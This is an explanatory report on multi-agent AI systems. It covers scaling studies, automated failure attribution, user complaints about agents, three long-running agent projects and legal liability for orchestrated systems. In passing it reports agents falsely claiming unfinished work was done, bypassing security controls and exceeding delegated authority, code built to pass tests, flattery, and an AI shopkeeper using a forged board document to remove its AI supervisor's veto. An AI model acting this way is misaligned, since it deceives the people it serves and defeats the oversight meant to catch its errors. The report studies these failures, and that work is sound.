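An orchestrator may cause most of a system's failures and still prevent many others. To find out whether it prevents failures, researchers have to run the same tasks without one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The expanded version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents, across six benchmarks. The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and a matched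 computing budget.

The "independent" agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The peers debated until they reached a consensus. The hybrid had an orchestrator but also let subagents talk to each other. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Error growth in the trace | Failure rate relative to one agent | Failures of coordination | Turns per task |
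|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | – | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 | 0% | 11.4 |
| Debating peers | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 | 3.2% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 | 1.8% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 | 12.4% | 44.3 |

The 17.2 and 4.4 in the third column estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work arose from failures between agents. The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the ratio calculated from their averages is 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for a team with an orchestrator. Once they allowed for other features of the arrangements, error growth had no significant effect on success.

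The orchestrator did reduce some errors. Independent agents left out a fact or relationship established earlier in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent under an orchestrator, and contradicted themselves in 16.8 percent, compared with 9.1 percent. The orchestrator compared reports before combining them, while the independent arrangement had no integrator. But coordination also took effort, so on average the orchestrated team did no better than one agent.

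The results behind that average varied widely by task. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team succeeded 63.1 percent of the time and a single agent 34.9 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. One subagent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third.

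Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. On a benchmark of real software repairs, where a single agent averaged 52.2 percent, every kind of team did slightly or moderately worse. Stronger models exceed the 45 percent threshold on more kinds of task, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that the two closed models they tested did worse with subagents.

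The small token budget limits how far these results apply. A trial used 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, shared among all the agents, whereas one of Anthropic's research subagents may use tens of thousands. Teams with larger budgets could read more and might do better. The two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues added later, one of them the software repairs, had only 20 tasks per combination, so the result for each combination is typically uncertain by 20 percentage points either way.

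A coordinator may have a larger advantage when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (2026) compared a single agent coordinating for everyone with teams in which each agent represented its own user. The teams could do worse in all four environments, even when each agent acted reasonably for its own user.

It is less clear whether an owner who can afford only one strong model should make it the orchestrator. In Kim and colleagues' test on web research, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, for all three companies' models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found the reverse: changing the lead agent altered scores significantly, while changing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. But the paper attributes part of this result to its scoring. Graders awarded points for the content of the final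 document, so a lead agent that wrote more scored higher whatever the specialists had contributed.

### Finding the agent and the step

Counts like these depend on people reading traces, which takes too long to do for every failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) therefore proposed automating failure attribution. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

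*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two measures researchers use to score an attribution method. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the right agent acted at the named step. If an agent acts at steps 3, 7 and 12 and errs at step 7, a method that names step 3 gets the agent right and the step wrong.

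| Method on Who&When | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original study, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 reading the whole trace | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| Causal graph, February 2026 | 77.0% | 44.8% |
| Filter followed by a model, August 2026 | 72.3% | 50.0% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present the causal graph in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. The causal graph's row averages their results on the benchmark's two parts. Their program splits the run into subtasks and describes a good result for each. It then works backwards from the failure to find the subtasks that fell short, the agents involved and the suspicious steps. Finally, it checks whether the error at each suspicious step started there or came from an earlier step.

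Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead trained a filter on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like. In a failed run, the filter picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. A language model then identifies the source of the failure from this shorter record. The filter improved all six methods the researchers tested it with, and raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 16.3 to 29.9 percent.

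Failures are still harder to trace in longer runs. The best method found the right step in 58.7 percent of the generally short runs from automatically generated systems, but in only 31.0 percent of the longer runs from human-designed systems. A developer using it on a long orchestrated run would look at the wrong step about two times in three.

The Who&When traces also omit the instructions and messages each agent received, which a developer would normally have. They record only what each agent wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this omission made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of the cases. In the clinic's booking service, for example, the agents' output would show that the calendar used Greenwich time and the reminder program used local time. Only the briefs would show whether a subagent had ignored the time zone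 the orchestrator specified or the orchestrator had not specified one.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete traces. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, their main method found the right agent 54 percent of the time and the right step 17 percent. With everything visible, it found the right agent 66 percent of the time and the right step 30 percent. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step, to see whether a change there would have prevented the failure, raised step accuracy to 33 percent. An owner who keeps only the final reports is therefore much less likely to find the faulty step.

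Human experts also disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement among Chen and colleagues' annotators was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before they discussed the uncertain cases. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "responsible" means.

### Two rules for one invented fact

Suppose the clinic asks its orchestrator for a budget for text-message reminders, and the run goes as follows.

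| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step save the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A research agent invents a price of 2 cents a message | Yes |
| 5 | The orchestrator multiplies that price correctly by the number of messages | There is no error to correct |
| 6 | A verifier, told to check every price against the supplier's list, approves the budget | Yes |
| 7 | The clinic receives a budget that is too low | – |

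Wang and colleagues use the rule that Who&When introduced. An error at step *t* is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there turns failure into success. The root cause is the earliest decisive error. The errors at steps 4 and 6 are both decisive, so the rule attributes the failure to the research agent at step 4. They give an invented fact as an example of a true root cause and describe later mistakes that rely on it as symptoms.

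Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Their paper describes a case in which an agent invents a fact at step 4 and a verifier misses it at step 6. The run could still recover at step 4, because the verifier had the job of catching such errors. It could no longer recover once the verifier missed the error, so they blame the verifier.

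The trace and the facts are the same in both cases, but the two rules differ on what each agent owed the others. A program that answers "step 4" is right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The choice of rule also affects accountability, because it determines which agent has to explain the result and which one the owner will change.

Each rule can miss an agent's repeated faults. If every failure begins with another agent's error, the earliest-error rule will never attribute a failure to the verifier, even if the verifier approves everything. The recovery rule will never attribute one to a research agent whose inventions the verifier should have caught, however many it produces. Suppose the research agent invents a price in ten runs and the verifier misses all ten. The earliest-error rule records ten faults by the research agent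 and the recovery rule records ten by the verifier, but the owner needs to know about both.

The same choice arises with the Coast Guard's lengthened boats. To the extent that weak hulls caused the damage, the earliest-error rule points to Bollinger's strength calculation, and the recovery rule to the Coast Guard's acceptance of the first boat without confirmation that the American Bureau of Shipping had checked its strength. Courts apply their own tests of liability, but an agency deciding what to fix would want to correct both steps.

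The recovery rule is better for judging a checker, provided someone gave the checker that job and the means to do it. If the clinic's verifier could not open the supplier's price list, the fault lies with whoever wrote its brief or set its permissions. On HealthCare.gov, CMS had never clearly assigned the integrator's job, so it would be hard to say whose failure to recover was decisive. The earliest-error rule is easier to apply because it doesn't require that jobs were clearly assigned, but it also gives an owner less reason to assign them.

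Wang and colleagues give an example in which even the first error is uncertain. An orchestrator was looking for somewhere within a five-minute walk. It noted the limit at step 14, a web-browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. The browsing agent may have been careless, or the orchestrator may not have passed on the limit clearly enough.

Sometimes no agent is to blame, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out a broken test, a missing permission or a badly written task. A developer can rerun the same task with a different agent or in a different environment to see whether the failure recurs. If the evidence still fits several causes, the verdict should be "unresolved". The guide also advises recording a program's proposed culprit separately from the attribution that a person signs. This matters because even the best program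 is wrong about which step caused the failure half the time.

### Asking the agents who was at fault

Most attribution methods give the whole trace to one outside model. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) instead asked the agents that had done the work to identify what had failed. Each agent reviewed its own part of the run, noted anything odd in the others' behaviour and listed any components it suspected. It then voted privately on which components had failed, and a program combined the votes. The possible causes included software, equipment and people as well as agents.

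The researchers tested three models on 121 cases from Who&When and on two new sets of runs with planted faults, one from a system for children's robot-assisted walking therapy and one from a twelve-agent stock-trading system. In the full version, the agents read each other's assessments and questioned each other before voting. This version beat a single outside model in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. Voting without the sharing and questioning beat the outside model in all nine, by up to 50 percentage points.

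Sharing made the agents agree on a suspect, often the wrong one. Having them question each other broke up that agreement, but they were still less accurate than when they voted independently, and the questioning multiplied the cost.

Full disclosure helped the groups of agents that Li and colleagues studied, perhaps because those agents shared facts, whereas the document in *POIROT* also listed each agent's suspects and highlighted any component that more than one agent had flagged. An orchestrator investigating a failure could therefore ask its subagents what they saw, but not show them each other's accusations until all of them have voted.

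Agents that review their own work are still not an independent check, especially if they are copies of one model.

### Failures that users report

Attribution starts only after someone has noticed a failure, and benchmarks detect failures by comparing the final result with a correct answer or a list of requirements. A person who hands work to an agent may also care about what the work cost, whether the agent stayed within its instructions and whether its report was true. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found that a lead agent could silently fail to act, or the parties' records could contradict each other, without affecting the final score.

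Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected such complaints from users in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and left out those in which the agent simply couldn't do the task. A language model found 4,367 posts describing a failure in the agent's conduct. These posts contained 6,623 instances of failure, which the researchers sorted into 23 types.

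The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent of instances, was that an agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were that an agent ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 percent), departed from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5 percent), or reported actions it had not taken (10.3 percent). Only 0.6 percent concerned delegation, such as starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too much power. Users may rarely see those decisions, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that agents delegate well.

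Posts on Reddit show what annoys people enough to write about it, which may not be what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered each type of failure. Each participant judged five types.

| Type of failure | Share of reported instances | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
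| Giving way to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The two columns were almost unrelated across all 23 types. Participants' memories were no better a guide. When the researchers asked them to recall a failure before showing them scenarios, nobody mentioned flattery, though most of those later asked about it had experienced it.

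Participants rated the most serious types of failure as the hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match). These types included bypassing security controls, taking drastic action without asking, delegating beyond what the user had allowed and falsely reporting work as done. Users can see flattery in the agent's reply, but a disabled safeguard may appear only in the trace.

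Part of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity. People who had never experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had experienced it did. Failure types that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to get higher ratings on both measures. The experience counts can understate failures that are hard to notice, since people can report only the failures they noticed. The sample was also small, and most of the Reddit posts came from programmers and hobbyists.

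After a failure, users most often planned to change their instructions. When an agent had misreported its work, they tended to plan on checking the work themselves. One participant, who found that an agent had gone beyond its task, discarded all the agent's changes and redid the repair by hand. The participant still expected to delegate again, but now reads the full list of changes before accepting them "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

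## Three long-running projects and who checked the work

It is practical to read every change before accepting it when the job is a small repair, but not when agents write a million lines of code in a week. Three projects from late 2025 and early 2026 lasted from a week to several months, and their makers tried different ways of checking the work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an integrating agent and a judge while its agents wrote a web browser. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, relied on tests while parallel agents wrote a compiler. Anthropic also put an AI manager in charge of an AI shopkeeper.

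### Cursor's browser

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that Cursor's agents ran for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a browser called FastRender. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once, according to an interview in Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026).

Cursor first gave all the agents equal status. They claimed tasks in one shared file, which an agent had to lock while making an entry. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks helped, but the agents still chose small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole browser work.

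Cursor then divided the roles, as Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains in more detail. A planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the job was finished. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The combined executor then had too much to do. Among other faults, it reported that it had finished when it had not, which is the kind of mistake a judge could catch.

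In the final design, planners write no code and leave no planning to the workers, though a planner can give part of its area to a subplanner. Each worker returns a written handoff to the planner that requested the task, covering its results, its concerns and any departures from the plan. The January post describes a judge in the system that wrote the browser, but Lin does not mention bringing the judge back, so it is unclear how long it lasted.

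Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that every change had to pass through and that was responsible for quality control across the whole project and for resolving conflicts. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, changes piled up, so Cursor dropped the role and left the workers to resolve conflicts themselves. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Removing the integrator cleared the queue, but then no agent examined every change.

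Requiring every commit to be correct caused a similar jam. One typo could stop everybody's work while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon. But the agents wrote in Rust, where one such error can stop a program from compiling, so a large program may hardly ever build. Lin concluded that the method needs a "green" branch, a copy that an agent regularly repairs before release.

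### What outsiders found in the code

Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and that Cursor had published neither build instructions nor a version known to work. The browser may have compiled earlier, since 100 commits represent only six minutes of work at the peak rate, but these findings show that Cursor announced the project without the clean copy its own method needed.

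Cursor soon fixed the build. Willison followed the new instructions on 19 January and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Pages were legible but had obvious flaws, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. On Hacker News, the original critic agreed that the latest version passed the compiler's check, but suspected that people had patched it by hand because the user names in the project's history changed. Lin later wrote that the system had needed no intervention once it started. Both could be right if somebody tidied the code after the long run.

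Other problems would not have shown up in any build test. Cursor had described the browser as built from scratch, yet the agents used an existing library for some of the page layout. Lin told Willison that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. One agent apparently added a ready-made JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished the project's own. That was a sensible way to complete its task, but it went against the project's purpose. Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the Servo browser engine, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti", according to R&D World.

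The critic then built a smaller browser by steering a single agent for three days. The browser had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and used no outside Rust libraries (Willison, *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"*, 2026). Since a person directed the agent throughout, the result is stronger evidence for close human supervision than for working with one agent.

### Cursor's second attempt

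In July 2026, Lin conceded in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software". By then Cursor had redesigned the system, and it compared the old and new versions on a different job. The agents had to write a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no source code or internet access, and did not know that Cursor would grade them on a test suite of millions of queries with known answers.

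After four hours, the new version passed between 73 and 85 percent of the test, depending on the models, while the old version passed between 11 and 77 percent. Every run of the new version eventually passed the whole test. With Fable 5 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the old version also passed the whole test, but it used 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new version. In another run of the old version, the agents created three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language. The test checked only whether the answers were right, so it could not reveal such duplication.

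The new version brought back part of the integrator's job. When two changes collide, a neutral agent merges them while other changes go ahead without waiting. Collisions were also far less common, because Cursor had improved how planners divided the work. With Grok 4.5 as the model, the old version had more than 70,000 collisions in under two hours, and the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

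Cursor also experimented with giving reviewers different information. One might read a worker's entire transcript, while another might see only its output. No single reviewer caught everything. Lin suspects that combining them did much to maintain quality, but Cursor changed many things at once, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

### Carlini's compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, so a fault in it can silently create faults in the programs it compiles. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote one from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

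No agent acted as orchestrator. Each one usually took the next obvious problem and claimed it by putting a small lock file in a shared folder. These locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each covered a single task, so the agents did not have to queue for one file.

The agents coordinated mostly through tests. An agent picked a failing test, worked on the compiler until the test passed, and moved on. Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' working environment, including the tests. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added a stricter automatic check on each commit.

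This approach stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is one enormous task. All the agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. A kernel that fails to start also doesn't show which of its many files the compiler mistranslated. Carlini's solution was to use GCC, a long-established compiler, as a trusted reference:

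1. A test program compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. It combines all the files into one kernel and tries to run it.
3. If the kernel works, the fault is not in the files from Claude's compiler. If it fails, the program recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.
4. An agent fixes the fault it has found, while other agents work on faults in other files.
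5. Once the individual files work, a further search looks for pairs of files that fail together.

Suppose 64 files came from Claude's compiler and one is bad. If the program replaces half of the remaining suspect files with GCC's versions in each build, it can identify the bad file in six more builds.

The last step was necessary because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. For example, a function in one file may call a function in another, and both may use the same limited block of memory. If Claude's compiler makes each function use slightly more memory than GCC does, either function might fit alongside a GCC-compiled version of the other, but the two Claude-compiled versions would not fit together. Repeated halving can miss this because the two files may end up in different halves, each of which works. Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps removing items from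 a failing set as long as the failure remains. It stops when removing any one item would make the failure disappear.

The pairs were cross-component failures, and the method found them without any agent understanding the whole kernel. Building and starting the complete kernel was also an end-to-end test, a kind of test that CMS never completed for HealthCare.gov. But the method requires a trusted version of the system whose parts can replace the new ones. The clinic could use it only if it had an older booking service whose calendar and reminder program each worked with the new parts.

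### What the compiler's tests missed

The compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites, but Carlini listed several faults. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with optimisation turned off. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The code that starts Linux on x86 processors has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took over 60, so the compiler called GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed.

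Users soon found more problems. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a benchmark summary, reports that the compiler at first failed on "Hello World", the traditional beginner's program, because it could not find standard files on the tester's computer. It also reports that the compiler's optimisation settings had no effect.

Random testing exposed more dangerous faults. Testers gave the compiler 101 programs from each of two generators, and it silently mistranslated 14 from one and 5 from the other. Regehr (2026), whose research group had created the generators, reduced failing programs to a few lines each and had OpenAI's Codex agent fix the causes. After eleven fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 new programs from each generator produced no mistranslations. A failure rate above about 1.5 in 100,000 is therefore unlikely for programs of these kinds. But the generators cover only part of the C language,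 and Regehr did not examine whether the fixes were well designed.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, had read the code in February. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) judged that several design choices were meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and predicted that the compiler would not work well beyond those tests. Regehr's results partly contradict this prediction, since eleven repairs were enough for the compiler to handle a wide range of unfamiliar programs. The results do not settle Lattner's criticism of the design, because random tests cannot assess it.

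### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and later in New York and London. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

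Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many, or nearly 90 percent of the total. Discounts fell in number by about 80 percent and the shop gave away half as many items, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. On a $10 item, a 20 percent discount costs the shop $2 and a full refund costs $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five avoided discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, its manager.

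Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks that training the models to be helpful made them act more like a friend than a business. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Neither objected when an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, and another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Cash could refuse requests, which gave it more power than the chief executive in Anthropic's later game-writing experiment, but its judgement was little better than that of the agent it supervised.

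The system did worse in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where Anthropic let reporters test it. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to To Vima. Claudius later told Cash, the agent supervising it, that the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions. The claim came from a forged document, but Cash accepted it after the two had talked, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. Everything in the shop was then free again.

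Written procedures worked better. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and compares such procedures to an institution's memory of past mistakes. Other changes made errors less likely or less costly. Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, could collect payment before ordering, and could not buy anything without a person's help.

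The shop's recovery can't be credited to the procedures alone, because Anthropic also introduced newer models and better tools, and staff were tiring of pressing for deals. A checklist also offers little help with events nobody expected. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### Comparing the checks

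| Check | What it caught or reduced | What it missed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating agent (browser) | Conflicts between workers' changes | Held up hundreds of workers |
| External test (compiler and SQLite copy) | Files and pairs of files that broke the kernel; wrong database answers | Faults on unfamiliar programs; inefficient output; duplicated code |
| Supervising agent (shop) | Many discounts and free items | Refunds and credits; an illegal contract; a forged board decision |
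| Written procedure (shop) | Unrealistic prices and delivery times | Situations nobody had foreseen |
| Outside readers and testers (all three) | A browser that would not build; poor design; eleven compiler faults; the onion contract | Usually arrived after the work was done |

The checker's independence explains some of the differences between the projects. GCC gave the same result however confident an agent was, while Cash shared its subordinate's tendency to please. But Cursor's integrator failed because it was too slow. Its judgement may have been good, but Cursor did not report how many faults the integrator caught.

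The outside readers were independent and found serious problems, but they could examine the browser and the compiler only because the companies had published the code. A business that uses agents on private software would have to hire such readers or give them access. GAO did not depend on Boeing's goodwill in the same way when it audited Future Combat Systems.

Newer products are designed differently. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* includes a verifier that checks the other agents' work. In September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced that Cursor now sells a product in which one coordinator directs thousands of subagents over months of work.

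These three projects don't show which check is best. They involved different tasks and models, and much of the evidence comes from their makers. They also had different aims: Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, while Anthropic wanted people to try to trick Claudius. None of the projects removed one check while keeping everything else the same. A company could do that by repeating a single job and leaving out a different check each time. Cursor's new runs on the SQLite job cost between $1,339 and $10,565 each, so a large developer could afford many repetitions.

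## Who is answerable in law for an orchestrated system

Suppose the clinic with the booking service replaces its own software with bought products. Its new orchestrator comes from a platform company and calls a calendar subagent from a second company and a reminder subagent from a third. The calendar subagent writes dates with the day first, and the reminder subagent reads them with the month first. Each follows its own specification. A patient on a blood-thinning drug has an appointment on 4 March to check her dose, but her reminder gives the date as 3 April. During the extra thirty days she has a serious bleed.

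The fault is easy to miss in testing. A well-built reminder subagent will read 25/03 correctly because there is no twenty-fifth month, and 3 March is the same in either order. The subagent misreads only 132 dates a year, so a test that used any other date would pass. The clinic's receptionist had approved the reminder in a batch of 300.

### Many hands and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person did. He also rejected blaming the whole group, which in practice may mean that nobody is held responsible. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In the clinic's case this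 approach might excuse everyone, because neither supplier knew how the other wrote dates.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite danger in 2019. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of a machine they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. At the clinic, the nearest human is the receptionist. 3 April looked like an ordinary date, and if she spent ten minutes on the batch, she had two seconds for each reminder.

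Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that orchestration makes the many-hands problem worse. In a human organisation, the chain of command usually settles who is ultimately responsible. An orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its subagents' reasoning, and a subagent controls its own work but lacks the wider context, so neither is clearly responsible.

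The description fits the clinic, but Solozobov goes too far in holding that attribution is "structurally impossible" unless the agents keep linked records of what they delegated. Chen and colleagues' method found the right agent in 54 percent of failed runs without access to the agents' inputs. The orchestrator's poor view is also partly a design choice, since the platform company could have had it request a sample date from each subagent.

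Nobody can sue an AI model, so identifying the agent at fault would not give the patient a defendant. A penalty also would not influence a model the way it influences an employee. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), people act more carefully because they know their actions can affect their own future, while the consequences of an AI system's error fall on those around it.

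### California's ban on one excuse

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces, is broad enough to include the orchestrator and both subagents, so the ban applies to all four businesses.

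The bill's sponsor had a simpler situation in mind. Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. Removing this excuse leaves a company with a single chatbot few other ways to avoid responsibility, but when four businesses are involved, each can still blame the other three.

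The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new liability, so the patient would still have to prove her case under existing law. The general rule, as summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

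Each supplier could show that its product handled dates exactly as documented. The platform company could point out that the clinic chose the two subagents. The clinic could reply that it had no reason to expect reputable products to handle the date differently.

If the patient wins but one of the defendants cannot pay, the jury's division of fault affects how much she receives. Under a rule California voters adopted in 1986, each defendant at fault is liable for all of her economic losses, but only for its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. Suppose the jury awards $100,000 for medical costs and $200,000 for pain, and assigns half the fault to the platform company. If that company is bankrupt, she can collect all of the medical costs from the other defendants but only half of the award for pain, so she loses a third of the total.

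### Europe's product rules

Now suppose the clinic is in Berlin. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Earlier products remain under rules from 1985, which did not clearly cover software.

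Under the directive, a product that meets its specification is still defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must take into account the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be connected to the product. This requirement deals with cross-component failure more directly than California's law does. The patient could argue that a reminder tool sold for use with other companies' calendars should not guess what 04/03 means.

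Which company counts as the manufacturer depends on who put the system together:

- If the platform company sold all three agents as one package, it is the manufacturer of the whole. A supplier is also liable if its own component was defective and made the package defective. It escapes liability if the fault lay in the design of the package or in the platform company's instructions.
- If the clinic picked the agents and connected them itself, the clinic may be the manufacturer, because the directive includes those who make a product for their own use.

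When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others. If one goes bankrupt, the remaining companies bear the loss rather than the patient.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim involving a complicated system. Once the patient has a plausible claim, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. The court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that has already deleted its records. If the clinic's system deleted traces after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, the trace would be gone before the patient arrived on 3 April.

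The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but a patient who lost only a day's pay could not claim under it. The European Commission proposed a companion law on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's own law.

### The AI Act's supply chain

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that regulators enforce, mostly before any harm occurs. Its strictest rules for AI systems in use apply to those it classes as high-risk. An appointment reminder would not normally be one of them. If the clinic also let the orchestrator decide which emergency patients to see first, that use would be high-risk. By changing the system's purpose, the clinic would become its "provider" in law, with the heaviest set of duties.

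A provider must test the complete system. It must also have a written agreement with each component supplier that sets out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The Act gives the provider a job that CMS never clearly assigned on HealthCare.gov, and entitles it to information from its suppliers. A small clinic could become a provider, and so take on that job, without realising it.

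High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Solozobov points out that no single log would contain the whole of a decision that several agents made together. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules for keeping AI safe, and that experts warned existing law might not cover rogue agents.

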